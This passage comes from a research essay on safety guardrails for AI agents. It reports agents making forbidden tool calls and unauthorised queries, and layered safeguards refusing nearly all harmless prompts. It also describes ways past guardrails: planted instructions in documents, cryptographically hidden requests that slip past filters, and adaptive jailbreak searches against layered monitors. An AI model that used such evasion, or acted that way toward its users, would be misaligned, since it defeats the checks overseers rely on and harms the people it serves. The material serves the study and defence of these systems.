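The medical share is the lowest and least certain. MedAgentBench had no safety policy, so the researchers used LLMs to generate one, partly with a standard hazard analysis method. They built 23 of the 34 medical rules. The benchmark already enforced one, and the other ten required medical knowledge the team lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug. Hospital staff could supply that knowledge, but the hospital would have to pay them to write the rules and keep them current.

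The last part of the study compared agents with and without the rules. All of them had the full policy in their instructions.

| Test | Model | Runs with a violation, no rules | Tasks completed, no rules | Tasks completed, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, 100 tasks | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
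| Medical records, 300 tasks | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records with hostile users, 50 tasks | GPT-5 | 62% | not measured | not measured |

With the rules on, the violation rate is 0% everywhere by construction. The researchers did not measure it, because they counted only violations of requirements that the rules enforce, and the rules reject every such violation.

The violation rates without rules may include runs that did no damage, because the researchers classed a run as unsafe if the agent couldn't supply a fact that the check required. Sankar and colleagues counted only forbidden calls that ran and changed data, and found them in 28 of 1,390 unguarded episodes, or 2%. The two studies used different models and policies, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the share of runs that do real damage is probably well below 20%.

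The gains in task success are more surprising, since one would expect refusals to get in the way. They were statistically significant for the in-car assistant and the medical agent, but not for the airline agents. The medical gain was also not significant when compared with a version of the agent that wrote its own web requests, which completed 64% of tasks. The safest reading is that these rules did not reduce task success and sometimes improved it.

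The study's explanation is that the agent learns from a refusal which requirement it broke and tries something else. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) adds that a small check can also help by stopping a wrong database change that would have made the task impossible to finish correctly.

Other studies report mixed results. With three leading models, Palumbo and colleagues found that rules raised success on τ²-bench from 74.7% to 81.5% for airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail. With five smaller models, Sankar and colleagues found that success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the guardrail refused without giving a reason. When it gave a reason, success was 70.9%, not significantly different from having no guardrail.

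### A language for rules

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets operators write rules without rebuilding the agent. Each rule has a trigger, one or more conditions and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action, or have an LLM reconsider the plan.

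When a rule's trigger occurs and its conditions hold, the response follows. How much this guarantees depends on the response and on whether the conditions are accurate. "Stop" blocks the action, whereas asking an LLM to reconsider leaves the decision to a model. A condition such as "is a family member" is only as reliable as the list of family members it is checked against.

Wang and colleagues tested rules for a simulated household robot on ten kinds of hazard, such as fire and electric shock. One rule let the robot pour liquid only onto things on an approved list. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category. With rules, it carried out none, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The team wrote the rules from descriptions of these same hazards, so the test didn't measure how the robot would handle other kinds.

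OpenAI's o1 model wrote less effective rules. They caught 87% of risky cases for an agent that runs code and prevented lawbreaking in five of eight driving scenarios. One rule banned pouring altogether, which would also stop a robot from watering a plant. Another didn't prohibit putting a kettle full of wine on the stove.

### Separating instructions from data

The gift-card attack succeeded because text from a delivery note influenced what the agent did. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to stop any such text from doing this, even in attacks that nobody has listed. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes how it divides the work between two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes the plan. A quarantined model handles untrusted material, and its output must fit a fixed format. A label on each piece of data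 records its source and who may have it, and code checks the labels before any tool runs.

If the pharmacy's letter contains a hidden line that changes the delivery address, CaMeL's privileged model still plans the renewal from the patient's request alone. The quarantined model reads the letter and might return a drug name and a dose. The hidden line can't add a step to the plan, and a policy can forbid any address that came from a letter. But if the policy accepts doses from letters, a false dose still gets through, because CaMeL controls where data may go but doesn't check whether it is true.

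The design treats the user's own request as trustworthy, even if somebody has tricked the patient into pasting in an attacker's text. Tallam and Miller point out that it doesn't inspect the agent's answers, so a summary could repeat a hidden instruction to a person who then follows it. Information can also leak indirectly. If the secret is a number and the agent repeats a harmless request that many times, anyone who sees the access log can learn the number.

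Tallam and Miller, who propose additions to CaMeL, report that it completes 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. We can't tell from that figure alone how many failures CaMeL causes, because an unprotected agent also fails some tasks. Palumbo and colleagues compared other defences, but not CaMeL, on the same benchmark, using one GPT-4o agent throughout. In every row below, the agent also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

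| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| An LLM picks which tools the task needs | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| Rules on the origin of each argument | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| No consequential action after reading untrusted text | 33.2% | 0.6% |

The strictest rule makes the agent nearly useless for many jobs and is hardly safer than the one above it. Letting an LLM choose the tools keeps the agent more useful, but it carries no guarantee and lets through over three times as many attacks as the rules on arguments. Some of the attacks counted in the table did no damage because the rules blocked the harmful call. Under the two rule sets, 0.2% and 0.3% of attacks took effect, and these worked through the agent's final reply, which the rules didn't check.

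Rules interfere little with legitimate tasks on the customer-service tests but a great deal here, probably because the two sets of rules serve different purposes. A rule against cancelling a flight that has already departed blocks a call that would have been wrong anyway, but a rule against acting on untrusted text also blocks a legitimate request to pay an invoice in an email.

The loss of task success therefore varies with the work. *NOMOS* lost about 5 percentage points on travel tasks, which is within the noise, and 76 points on tasks in the workplace chat program Slack. In a second test by Sankar and colleagues, the agent was allowed to read records but not to change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecoms, where few of the tasks required changes, completion stayed at about 75%. In medicine,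 the policy blocked even patient registration. An operator can avoid much of this loss by writing the permissions the job needs, but an attacker can try to use each new permission.

### "Clinically appropriate" is not a condition on a tool call

The main objection to enforceable rules is that they cover only what somebody foresaw and could express. A clinic can require that the dose matches the last prescription, that a kidney test is recent and that no listed interaction applies. A patient who says she goes a bit grey when she stands up may meet all these conditions and still need a doctor to review her dose.

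The Carnegie Mellon researchers found four kinds of requirement that code could not enforce: rules about the agent's tone, rules against inventing facts, some step-by-step procedures, and anything that depends on common sense. A designer can sometimes replace such a requirement with a cruder one that code can check. For example, the airline policy says not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and the researchers suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". That blocks one route for manipulation but would frustrate customers who ask in an ordinary sentence. In a clinic, a similar substitution could leave out an important symptom.

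An agent can also do harm through what it says. In the second test by Sankar and colleagues, five kinds of medical attack still succeeded between 21% and 37% of the time with the guardrail on. These included manipulating a diagnosis and ignoring a patient's allergies, which an agent can do in its reply without making any forbidden call.

Defenders of rules reply that a known gap in the rules is easier to manage than a learned filter's unknown miss rate. A clinic can go through its requirements, mark the ones that have no rule, and decide for each whether to have a nurse approve those cases, add an LLM judge, or take the task away from the agent. It can't do this for a learned filter's misses, because nobody knows beforehand which cases the filter will miss.

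Rules can also help in medicine when the requirement is about permission. Palumbo and colleagues tested a group of agents that looked for links between drugs and side effects and needed a supervisor's approval to consult official drug labels. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs when the requirement was only in their instructions, and none when a rule enforced it. They reached the right conclusion in all 15 runs either way.

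I find the reply convincing for gaps that someone has listed, but the shop in the refund example didn't know that its rule left out the gift card.

An omission like that, like a filter's miss, goes unnoticed until somebody exploits it. The shop's losses are at least limited, because the rule that didn't cover the gift card still limits the attacker to $200 per order. A clinic can set limits too, such as a 90-day supply, but a wrong dose can put a patient in hospital within the first week.

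## The case that guardrails cannot supply trust on their own

Sceptics accept that filters and rules reduce harm by blocking some of what an agent does, but deny that this can make the agent trustworthy. They think trustworthiness depends on the agent's competence and on the institution that runs it. A hospital pharmacist catches some of the doctors' prescribing errors, but having a good pharmacist is no reason to hire unqualified doctors. Sanchez, Russo and Conover (2025) make this claim philosophically, arguing that trustworthiness belongs to a network in which people still play a fundamental part, not to the artefact alone.

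Four arguments support the view that guardrails cannot supply trust on their own. A check weaker than the model it checks can't recognise everything the model can express. A series of steps can cause harm even when each step is acceptable. A guardrail may enforce the wrong policy. And trust requires someone who is accountable for what happens. If tests found no misses, the arguments about policy and accountability would still hold. The argument about acceptable steps would also hold if the testers had counted misses step by step, but the argument about weak checks would matter much less in practice.

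### A check weaker than the model

Every check adds cost and delay, so designers usually make the checking model much smaller than the main one. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that an attacker can in principle exploit this difference in size.

Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. One kind starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two large primes:

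r → r² → r⁴ → … → r^(2^t) (mod n)

Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. The puzzle's maker knows the two primes and can take a shortcut. For example, with r = 2, n = 7 × 11 = 77 and t = 10, a solver squares ten times and gets 16. The maker divides 2¹⁰ by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, keeps the remainder 4, and gets 2⁴ = 16 at once.

An attacker encrypts a forbidden request, using the answer to a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the attacker can have one write an innocent question about gardening with these digits in place of its usual random numbers. The target model recovers the digits from the question, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this question from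 an ordinary one about gardening.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.
- The filter runs much faster than the main model and has no access to the model's internals while in use.
- Honest users could send a great many different prompts, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through.
- The main model is one that decodes such prompts and obeys them.

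The last assumption limits the result's practical meaning the most. Ball and colleagues prove that such a model exists, but they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. In the later conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), Ball, Gluch and colleagues reply that an outside filter ought to work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. That is a fair answer to a vendor who promises a filter that works on any model, but a clinic only needs one that works on the model it uses, and the theorem doesn't estimate how often such a filter would miss something. The theorem also doesn't apply to the probe in Anthropic's final system, which reads the main model's own activations.

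A second theorem covers filters on answers, including filters more powerful than the model. It applies to harm that neither the model nor the filter can work out in advance. As an example, Ball and colleagues suggest a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They concede that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. That is true of many tool calls, including the shop's refunds, where code only has to compare an amount with a limit.

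*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a related limit without cryptography. For a model that can produce any text, an error-free guardrail exists only if some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the policy forbids it. No algorithm can decide for every program whether running it would ever delete a patient's record, so a filter that checks programs before they run must misclassify infinitely many of them. But a monitor that checks each action as the program runs, and can stop the program, enforces a ban on deletion exactly. Amer and colleagues add that their proof sets no minimum for the average error rate, so a filter may still be accurate enough for ordinary use.

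These results refute any general promise of a perfect filter, but they don't show that a particular filter is bad. They also give defenders of enforceable rules a good reason to check actions instead of text.

### Steps that are each acceptable

Suppose a colleague asks an office agent to book a spa session for a client, Mei Lin. The agent opens her record, which says she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, and then the session page, which describes a hot tub at 40 °C. It fills in the form correctly and confirms the booking. The request is legitimate, every page is truthful, and the agent is allowed to read them all. A check that receives one step at a time has no basis for blocking anything until the booking is made.

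The example comes from *SEAM*, for which Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built 600 office tasks of this kind, each with a harmless version (in Mei's case, water at 32 °C). To check that no single page reveals the danger, they asked a model whether it was safe to proceed. With all the pages, the model scored about 0.9 at telling harmful tasks from their harmless versions, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no discrimination. With only the client's page or only the session's page, it averaged 0.

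That score of 0.9 suggests that giving the check the whole task can work, and the shop's refund rule already uses some history by checking the ledger for earlier refunds. But seeing every step doesn't guarantee detection. In *AgentHazard* (2026), guard models flagged at most 5% of harmful tasks from the first step, and only 15% to 27% from all the steps together. The history must also contain the relevant facts. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) finds that what the record contains matters as much as how expressive the rules are, and warns that attackers can write to parts of the record.

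Measuring errors per step can also hide the risk over a whole task. If each step independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, a 20-step task has an 18% chance of including at least one harmful step. *G-CARB* (2026) describes a check that kept the rate of harmful steps within its limit while the average harm per task exceeded that limit. The paper proposes a ledger that adds up risk over the whole task.

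Some violations don't show even in a complete record of one task. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, consider an assistant that arranges meetings and may reveal when its user is free, but not why she is busy. Imagine two weeks with identical free slots. In one, Tuesday's busy block is an ordinary meeting, and in the other it is a confidential interview. If the assistant offers different slots in the two weeks because of the interview, its offers leak the secret, although every slot it offers is free. The policy therefore concerns pairs of runs:

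same request and same free slots ⇒ same slots offered

A single run cannot break a rule that requires an agent's runs to agree with each other. A monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will therefore never detect a violation, however intelligent it is. None of the six guardrails that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs.

Designers can get around this by comparing runs, though if the agent's answers vary at random, this takes many runs and gives only statistical evidence. They can also block any offer made after the agent has read a private reason, and accept the false alarms. Often it would be simpler to give the agent only the free and busy times, since its offers can't depend on reasons it never receives. When a violation does show within a single task, a guardrail that tracks the whole task can be enough. In one of Pandey and colleagues' tests,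 an agent's disclosures added up to more than the user had consented to in 22 of 60 runs, and a guardrail of this kind eliminated the problem.

The argument therefore works against single-step checks, which are common, but not against guardrails in general. *SEAM* also provides some evidence for the sceptics' view that competence matters, because its agents had no guardrails and their results varied widely with the model. General-purpose agents built on models such as DeepSeek and Qwen made the harmful booking in 71% to 92% of runs without extended reasoning, and in 18% to 52% with it. Agents built on Claude and GPT models did so in at most 3.6% of runs, although three of the five configurations achieved this partly by leaving much of the harmless work undone.

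Ignorance was not the main cause of the harmful bookings. When the user's instruction stated the conflict in one sentence, the general-purpose agents went ahead with the booking in only 1% to 22% of runs. A guardrail that collected the facts and told the agent about the conflict might prevent many such bookings, but Zhou and colleagues did not test one.

### Knowing what to specify

Testers measure a guardrail's miss rate only on the cases someone decided it should stop. If that decision is wrong, the guardrail can have no measured misses and still let patients come to harm. Amer and colleagues say of their own exact monitors that perfectly enforcing a policy doesn't show that the policy captures what safety requires.

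A clinic that wants a recent kidney test before each renewal has to specify how recent. An interval that suits a stable patient may be too long for one who has just been ill, and a list of exceptions will leave some out. Utah's licensing board and AI office have a similar dispute about what a safe renewal involves, not about whether software can enforce it.

People who work on medical agents describe the same difficulty. Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 of them in the United States for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*. One, a professor of medicine and chief data scientist, said "we don't know what are the metrics that matter". He thought a moderate error rate might be tolerable in primary care, where a follow-up visit allows correction, but not in an emergency room. Another described ordering a wheelchair, which involves nurses, doctors, administrators and many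 forms. A guardrail that checked only the forms could approve them all, and the patient could still go home without a wheelchair.

Formal methods don't remove the difficulty. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a mathematical study of runtime guardrails, certifies that a policy is enforced only relative to the judgments built into it. If the policy forbids emails that contain personal information, a fallible judge still has to decide which emails contain it.

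Blocking more when in doubt is not always safe either. Amer and colleagues argue that an overly broad ban can keep someone from getting a warning or remedy they need. For instance, a clinic might forbid its agent to tell patients to stop a prescribed drug. The ban would prevent some bad advice, but it would also keep the agent from urgently warning a patient whose face is swelling after the first tablet.

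Defenders of guardrails can reply that medicine has always worked with incomplete instructions. Hospitals revise their guidelines after accidents, and a clinic can change a line of code in an afternoon but needs years to change the habits of forty doctors. Cases that no rule covers can go to a nurse. This is a good reply, but it relies on people who notice that a rule is wrong and have the authority to change it. Amer and colleagues call for named people with the information, time and authority to challenge outcomes, revise policies or suspend the system. Someone must also recognise that a case is unusual, and when no rule covers it, the agent may have to do so.

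### Someone who answers for it

A patient relies on her pill box to keep the days of the week apart. If a lid breaks, she is annoyed, but she has no grievance against the box. She trusts her pharmacist, who owes her an explanation for a wrong pill and may lose her licence over it. Karl de Fine Licht defends the "accountability view", which explains this difference by defining trust as a kind of reliance tied to accountability. Guardrails can give people better grounds for relying on an agent by making it more dependable, but they can't owe anyone an explanation.

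Not all philosophers would restrict trust in this way. Al, in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, lists the objections that some people experience trust in AI systems and that we trust animals and institutions, which are not persons. Al still concludes that the concept doesn't suit relations between people and AI. The example of institutions arguably helps the sceptics, since a patient who trusts her clinic has somewhere to complain. A hospital needn't settle what "trust" means, because accountability is on NIST's list regardless.

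Interviews by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues suggest that accountability is missing in practice. Between August and December 2025, the researchers held 45-to-60-minute video interviews with developers, clinicians, and people who install AI systems in hospitals. They used grounded theory, which builds categories from what participants say instead of testing an existing hypothesis. They identified three tensions in the transcripts that reinforce one another.

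The participants did not agree on what "agentic" means. Developers spoke of planning and using tools, while clinicians often meant a workflow with fixed steps. The systems also had far less autonomy than advertised. Nearly every participant confirmed that the systems needed continuing human oversight, and one called them "0% autonomous". Evaluations focused on technical performance and neglected how a system fits into clinical work and whether clinicians trust it to the right degree.

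Aránguiz Dias and colleagues argue that the result is an "accountability vacuum". Developers describe their product as just a tool, hospitals point to the vendor's promises that it works autonomously, and the clinician remains liable whether or not she follows the system's advice.

Twenty interviews can't establish how common this is. Most participants worked in universities, academic hospitals or technology companies, few were front-line clinicians without a technical background, and patients and regulators were barely represented. The finding about oversight is also weaker evidence against guardrails than it may appear, because hospitals keep a human in charge partly for legal and liability reasons and might do so even if the software never erred. Having a human in charge also doesn't establish how many errors that person catches.

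Contracts and insurance may supply some of the accountability. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Doctronic's malpractice insurance holds its system to the same standard as a physician. That could help an injured patient get compensation, and it gives the insurer a reason to examine the company's error rates closely. But Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar cited by TechTarget, considers the state's contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures someone. An insurer also doesn't re-examine the patient or correct the clinic's protocol.

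Many defenders of guardrails accept that someone has to answer for the agent's actions, and the design by Khan and colleagues provides for this. In the first phase of the Utah pilot, a patient with a complaint can go to the practitioner who authorised her renewal. Once the company reviews only a sample, most renewals will have no such practitioner.

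## Do the layers fail independently?

Suppose the clinic puts two guardrails around its agent, and each misses one dangerous request in ten. If the second also misses one in ten of the requests that get past the first, the pair misses one in a hundred. If both miss exactly the same requests, the second guardrail adds no protection, and the pair still misses one in ten.

The difference between independent and correlated failures grows with the number of layers. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, they do so once in ten cases, and a single technique with a 1% failure rate would be safer than the ten combined.

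### The product rule and its correction

Let p₁ and p₂ be the miss rates of two guardrails that check the same cases. If they fail independently, their joint miss rate is p₁ × p₂. The exact formula has a second term:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) )

Here ρ is the correlation between the two guardrails' misses. It is 0 if a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the other misses, 1 if they miss exactly the same cases, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. An event with probability p has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)), so the square root in the formula is the product of the two guardrails' standard deviations. Multiplying ρ by it converts the correlation into a rate.

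Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, supplies real numbers. Two LLM judges each missed 59 of 560 dangerous actions, or 10.5%. Independent judges would both have missed about 6 of them, or 1.1%. In fact both missed 29, or 5.2%. Solving the formula for ρ gives

ρ = (0.0518 − 0.0111) / 0.0943 ≈ 0.43

When one judge missed an action, the other missed it about half the time.

Pairing a judge with a rule-based guardrail worked much better, even though the rules missed 13.4% of the actions, more than either judge. One judge missed 59 of the 560 actions, and the rules caught 52 of those. Together they missed 7 actions, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if they failed independently.

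### One rule layer and four judges

Yang ran these guardrails on 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, such as deleting a database or publishing a password. According to the labels, a guardrail should block 560 of them, allow 379 and warn about 180. The rule layer consisted of 174 text patterns. Three of the judges were Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and the fourth was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The guardrails received each action without the conversation that led to it, and could allow it, warn about it, block it or send it to a human for review.

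The actions came from three collections. The developers had tuned the rules on the first, which has 300 actions. They wrote the second, with 630 actions, after an early release of the rules, but whenever an action exposed a missing rule, they added the rule and kept the action. Only the third, with 189 actions, was not used to tune or extend the rules. Many of its actions involve cloud services and software supply chains. Yang also developed AgentTrust, the source of both the rules and the collections.

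To compare stacks whose layers have different miss rates, Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers":

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, √(p₁p₂) for two layers, and n is the number of independent layers, each missing at rate g, that would let through as much as the real stack does. The formula uses logarithms because the miss rates of independent layers multiply, so each such layer adds ln g to the logarithm of the combined miss rate. For the two judges above, n = ln 0.0518 / ln 0.1054 = 1.32, so together they were equivalent to about one and a third independent layers.

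Yang calculated every result twice, because a "review" verdict stops an action only if a human deals with it. The table shows some of the stacks under both counting rules.

| Stack | Joint misses if review counts as a catch | Equivalent layers | Joint misses if review counts as a miss | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku + Opus | 29 | 1.32 | 35 | 1.32 |
| Opus + Sonnet | 49 | 1.21 | 53 | 1.22 |
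| GPT-5.5 + Sonnet | 5 | 1.57 | 32 | 1.44 |
| All four judges | 5 | 1.79 | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rules + GPT-5.5 | 2 | 1.80 | 10 | 1.88 |
| Rules + Opus | 7 | 2.06 | 7 | 2.09 |

If review counts as a miss, any two judges are equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.4 independent layers, and rules paired with a judge are equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.1. If review counts as a catch, the ranges are 1.2 to 1.6 and 1.8 to 2.1. Either way, four judges are equivalent to fewer than two independent layers. The estimates based on five or fewer joint misses are very rough.

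Using judges from different companies helped little. Yang added a judge from a third vendor, DeepSeek, and tested it on two of the collections. Pairing it with any of the other four judges was worth 1.3 to 1.4 independent layers, about the same as pairing two Claude models. This suggests that GOV.UK Chat, which uses the same model to write and judge its answers, would not get an independent check just by switching to another vendor's judge. However, Yang compared judges with each other, not with the models that write the answers.

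A guardrail's own miss rate was also a poor guide to how much it would add to the other layers. An extra pack of cloud rules cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting review as a miss, but it caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through.

### When an escalation counts as a catch

GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to review, far more than any other layer. Its miss rate is 1.4%, the lowest of the four judges, if a human stops all 47, but an ordinary 9.8% if nobody reads them and the actions go ahead.

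Which layer a company buys can depend on whether it counts review as a catch or a miss. If review counts as a catch, the three Claude judges together missed 26 actions. Adding GPT-5.5 caught 21 of those and adding the rules caught 22, so the two look about equally good. If review counts as a miss, the three judges missed 32 actions, of which GPT-5.5 caught 13 and the rules caught 28.

Yang reports that five conclusions reversed when escalations stopped counting as catches, though some only weakened. For instance, the apparent advantage of pairing judges from different vendors halved. In all five cases, counting escalations as catches favoured the judge that escalated most. Yang had no data on human reviewers, so the study can't settle whether escalations should count. Counting them would make more sense for a clinic with a nurse on duty than for an agent that runs overnight with nobody watching.

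### How far the result goes

The study did not establish that rules and judges fail independently. Before calculating the relevant statistics, Yang set a standard for independence, which was that a miss by the rules should neither double nor halve the odds of a miss by the judge. None of the four pairs met this standard. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the data were compatible with anything from a third to ten times the odds. Yang therefore claims only to have detected no correlation, which is weaker than showing that there is none.

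The rules also had an advantage, since 473 of the 560 dangerous actions came from the two collections that had helped to shape them. The rules missed about 6% of those, but they missed 46 of the 87 (52.9%) in the third collection, which had played no part in shaping them. A layer with a miss rate that high lets through about half of what the other layer misses, even if the two fail independently. Each collection alone had too few cases to tell statistically whether the two kinds of pair differed.

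Yang's results were less favourable in a test on 558 risky shell commands from another team. The rules missed 77% of the commands, and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. On a scale from complete overlap in failures to full independence, pairs of rules and a judge were slightly less than halfway to independence, while pairs of judges were only 11% to 19% of the way.

The individual error rates were unstable. Two rounds of testing recorded the same version of Sonnet, but the model raised 6 false alarms on the 379 harmless actions in one round and 76 in the other. In the main test, the older Opus 4.8 answered nearly half of the batches that Yang sent to Opus 5, usually with no warning except a field in the logs. The difference between the two kinds of pair persisted despite these problems, which is the best reason to believe it.

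No attacker adapted to the guardrails in any of these tests. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of the 174 patterns, leaving only the judge to catch it.

### Seven layers and an adaptive attacker

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested a stack of seven layers against an attacker who adapts. The layers protected Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. Five could block a request: a filter for improbable text, a test for odd tokens, two linear probes on the model's activations, and a guard model with 8 billion parameters that classified prompts and answers. The other two changed how the model answered. One was a system prompt that encouraged refusals, and the other gave the model slightly scrambled copies of the prompt and returned an answer from the majority.

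The attacker wanted answers to 100 harmful requests. For each one, a program assembled prompts from a stock of framing sentences, then kept the most effective prompts and recombined them over 30 rounds. It searched for prompts that would get past whichever layer it faced.

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that "do the layers fail together?" can mean three things:

- If the attacker tailors its prompts to each layer separately, does it get answers to the same harmful requests?
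- When two layers receive the same prompt, do both let it through?
- How often does an attacker beat the whole stack?

The correlation formula applies when both layers are tested on the same prompts. If an attacker targets each layer separately, they might get an answer to the same request past each one using a different prompt that the other layer would have blocked. The results would then suggest that the layers' failures overlap, even though the two layers together would stop both prompts.

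Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, so Alotaibi and Ahmed needed a baseline for the separate attacks. They ran the same attack three times on the model without safeguards and checked whether it succeeded on the same requests. The correlation between runs averaged 0.62. A correlation of 0.6 between two safeguards may therefore be due entirely to differences between the requests.

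The main result was negative. The experiment found no clear evidence that any pair of layers overlapped more than two runs of the attack on a bare model, which served as the baseline. Excluding the guard model, the correlations between pairs of layers ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Five pairs exceeded the baseline, but by at most 0.026, while the three estimates behind the baseline differed from each other by 0.094. The layers were still far from independent, but the difficulty of the requests accounted for 71% of the average correlation.

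Two guardrails tested on the same prompts can correlate perfectly just because neither blocks anything. The text filter and one of the probes had a correlation of exactly 1 with each other and with the no-safeguard condition, because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts.

The results for the whole stack matter most to a buyer. The last column gives refusals on 100 harmless prompts.

| Safeguards on Vicuna-7B | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
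|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model only | 3% | 26% |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 57% | 82% |
| All seven layers | 2% | 83% |

Adding six layers to the guard model reduced successful attacks from 3.0% to 2.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and more than tripled refusals of harmless prompts. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, the full stack refused 398.

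Testing the layers one at a time would not have predicted these figures. Only 47% of attempts had beaten each of the six weaker layers separately, but 57% beat all six together. Tested separately, the seven layers refused 60 of the 100 harmless prompts between them, but the full stack refused 83. The extra 23 refusals arose from interactions between layers. For example, the model might answer when the prompt is scrambled or when the system prompt is cautious, but refuse when both are true.

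### A second kind of attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed then replaced the search program with a language model that read the target's replies and rewrote its own prompts. It tried about 24 prompts per request, compared with 720 for the search program. It succeeded less often than the search program against every layer except the guard model, where the success rate rose from 3% to 19%. The guard model had flagged the stock framing sentences as a jailbreak, but it let through requests that the language model had reworded to look harmless.

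The guard model stopped very little of the second attack, which succeeded in 22% of attempts against the bare model and 19% with the guard model in place. This comparison may be slightly unfair to the guard model, because searches against a layer could build on prompts from the search against the bare model. The cautious system prompt was useless against the first attack, which succeeded 75% of the time, but it held the second to 7%.

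A company that tested only against the first attack would have kept the guard model and dropped the system prompt. This is a reason to keep different kinds of layers even when some seem unnecessary, although refusals of harmless prompts limit how many a service can use.

These results call for some caution. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested Vicuna-7B and repeated the work on Llama-2-7b-chat, both 2023 models that are tiny by current standards. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the first attack succeeded on only about 15 of 100 requests, too few to compare the layers properly. LLMs graded most of the answers, and a human agreed with the main grader 79% of the time on a sample it had graded consistently. The attacks were single messages to a chatbot with no tools. A bank would most need to know how well a rule layer and a judge together stop an adaptive attacker, and neither this study nor Yang's tested that.

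### Why failures coincide

Engineers learned about this problem long before language models existed. In the 1980s, some hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions and taking a majority vote. Knight and Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and were told not to discuss it with each other.

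In a million tests, six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave the right results more than 99.9% of the time. But the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked them which parts had been hardest.

Supporters of the method objected, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing the work. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, and the finding held up. They gave the agents the same specification and obtained 48 working programs from different models and in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million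 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Difficulty alone can produce a strong correlation. Suppose that nine in ten dangerous requests are easy to recognise and each judge misses 4% of them, while one in ten is hard and each judge misses 70%. Each judge then misses 10.6% overall:

0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.106

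Now suppose the judges are as independent as possible, so that on any particular request a miss by one has no effect on the other. Their joint miss rate is still

0.9 × 0.04² + 0.1 × 0.70² = 0.050

That is 5.0%, where the product rule predicts 1.1%. These invented figures almost match Yang's real ones. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the general form, which goes back to work on software reliability by Eckhardt and Lee. If a(x) and b(x) are the chances that each check misses case x, then

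joint miss rate = (average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive whenever the cases that are hard for one check tend to be hard for the other. In the clinic, for example, most judges will catch a request for ten times the usual dose, but a message from a patient who says she goes a bit grey when she stands up is hard for all of them to assess.

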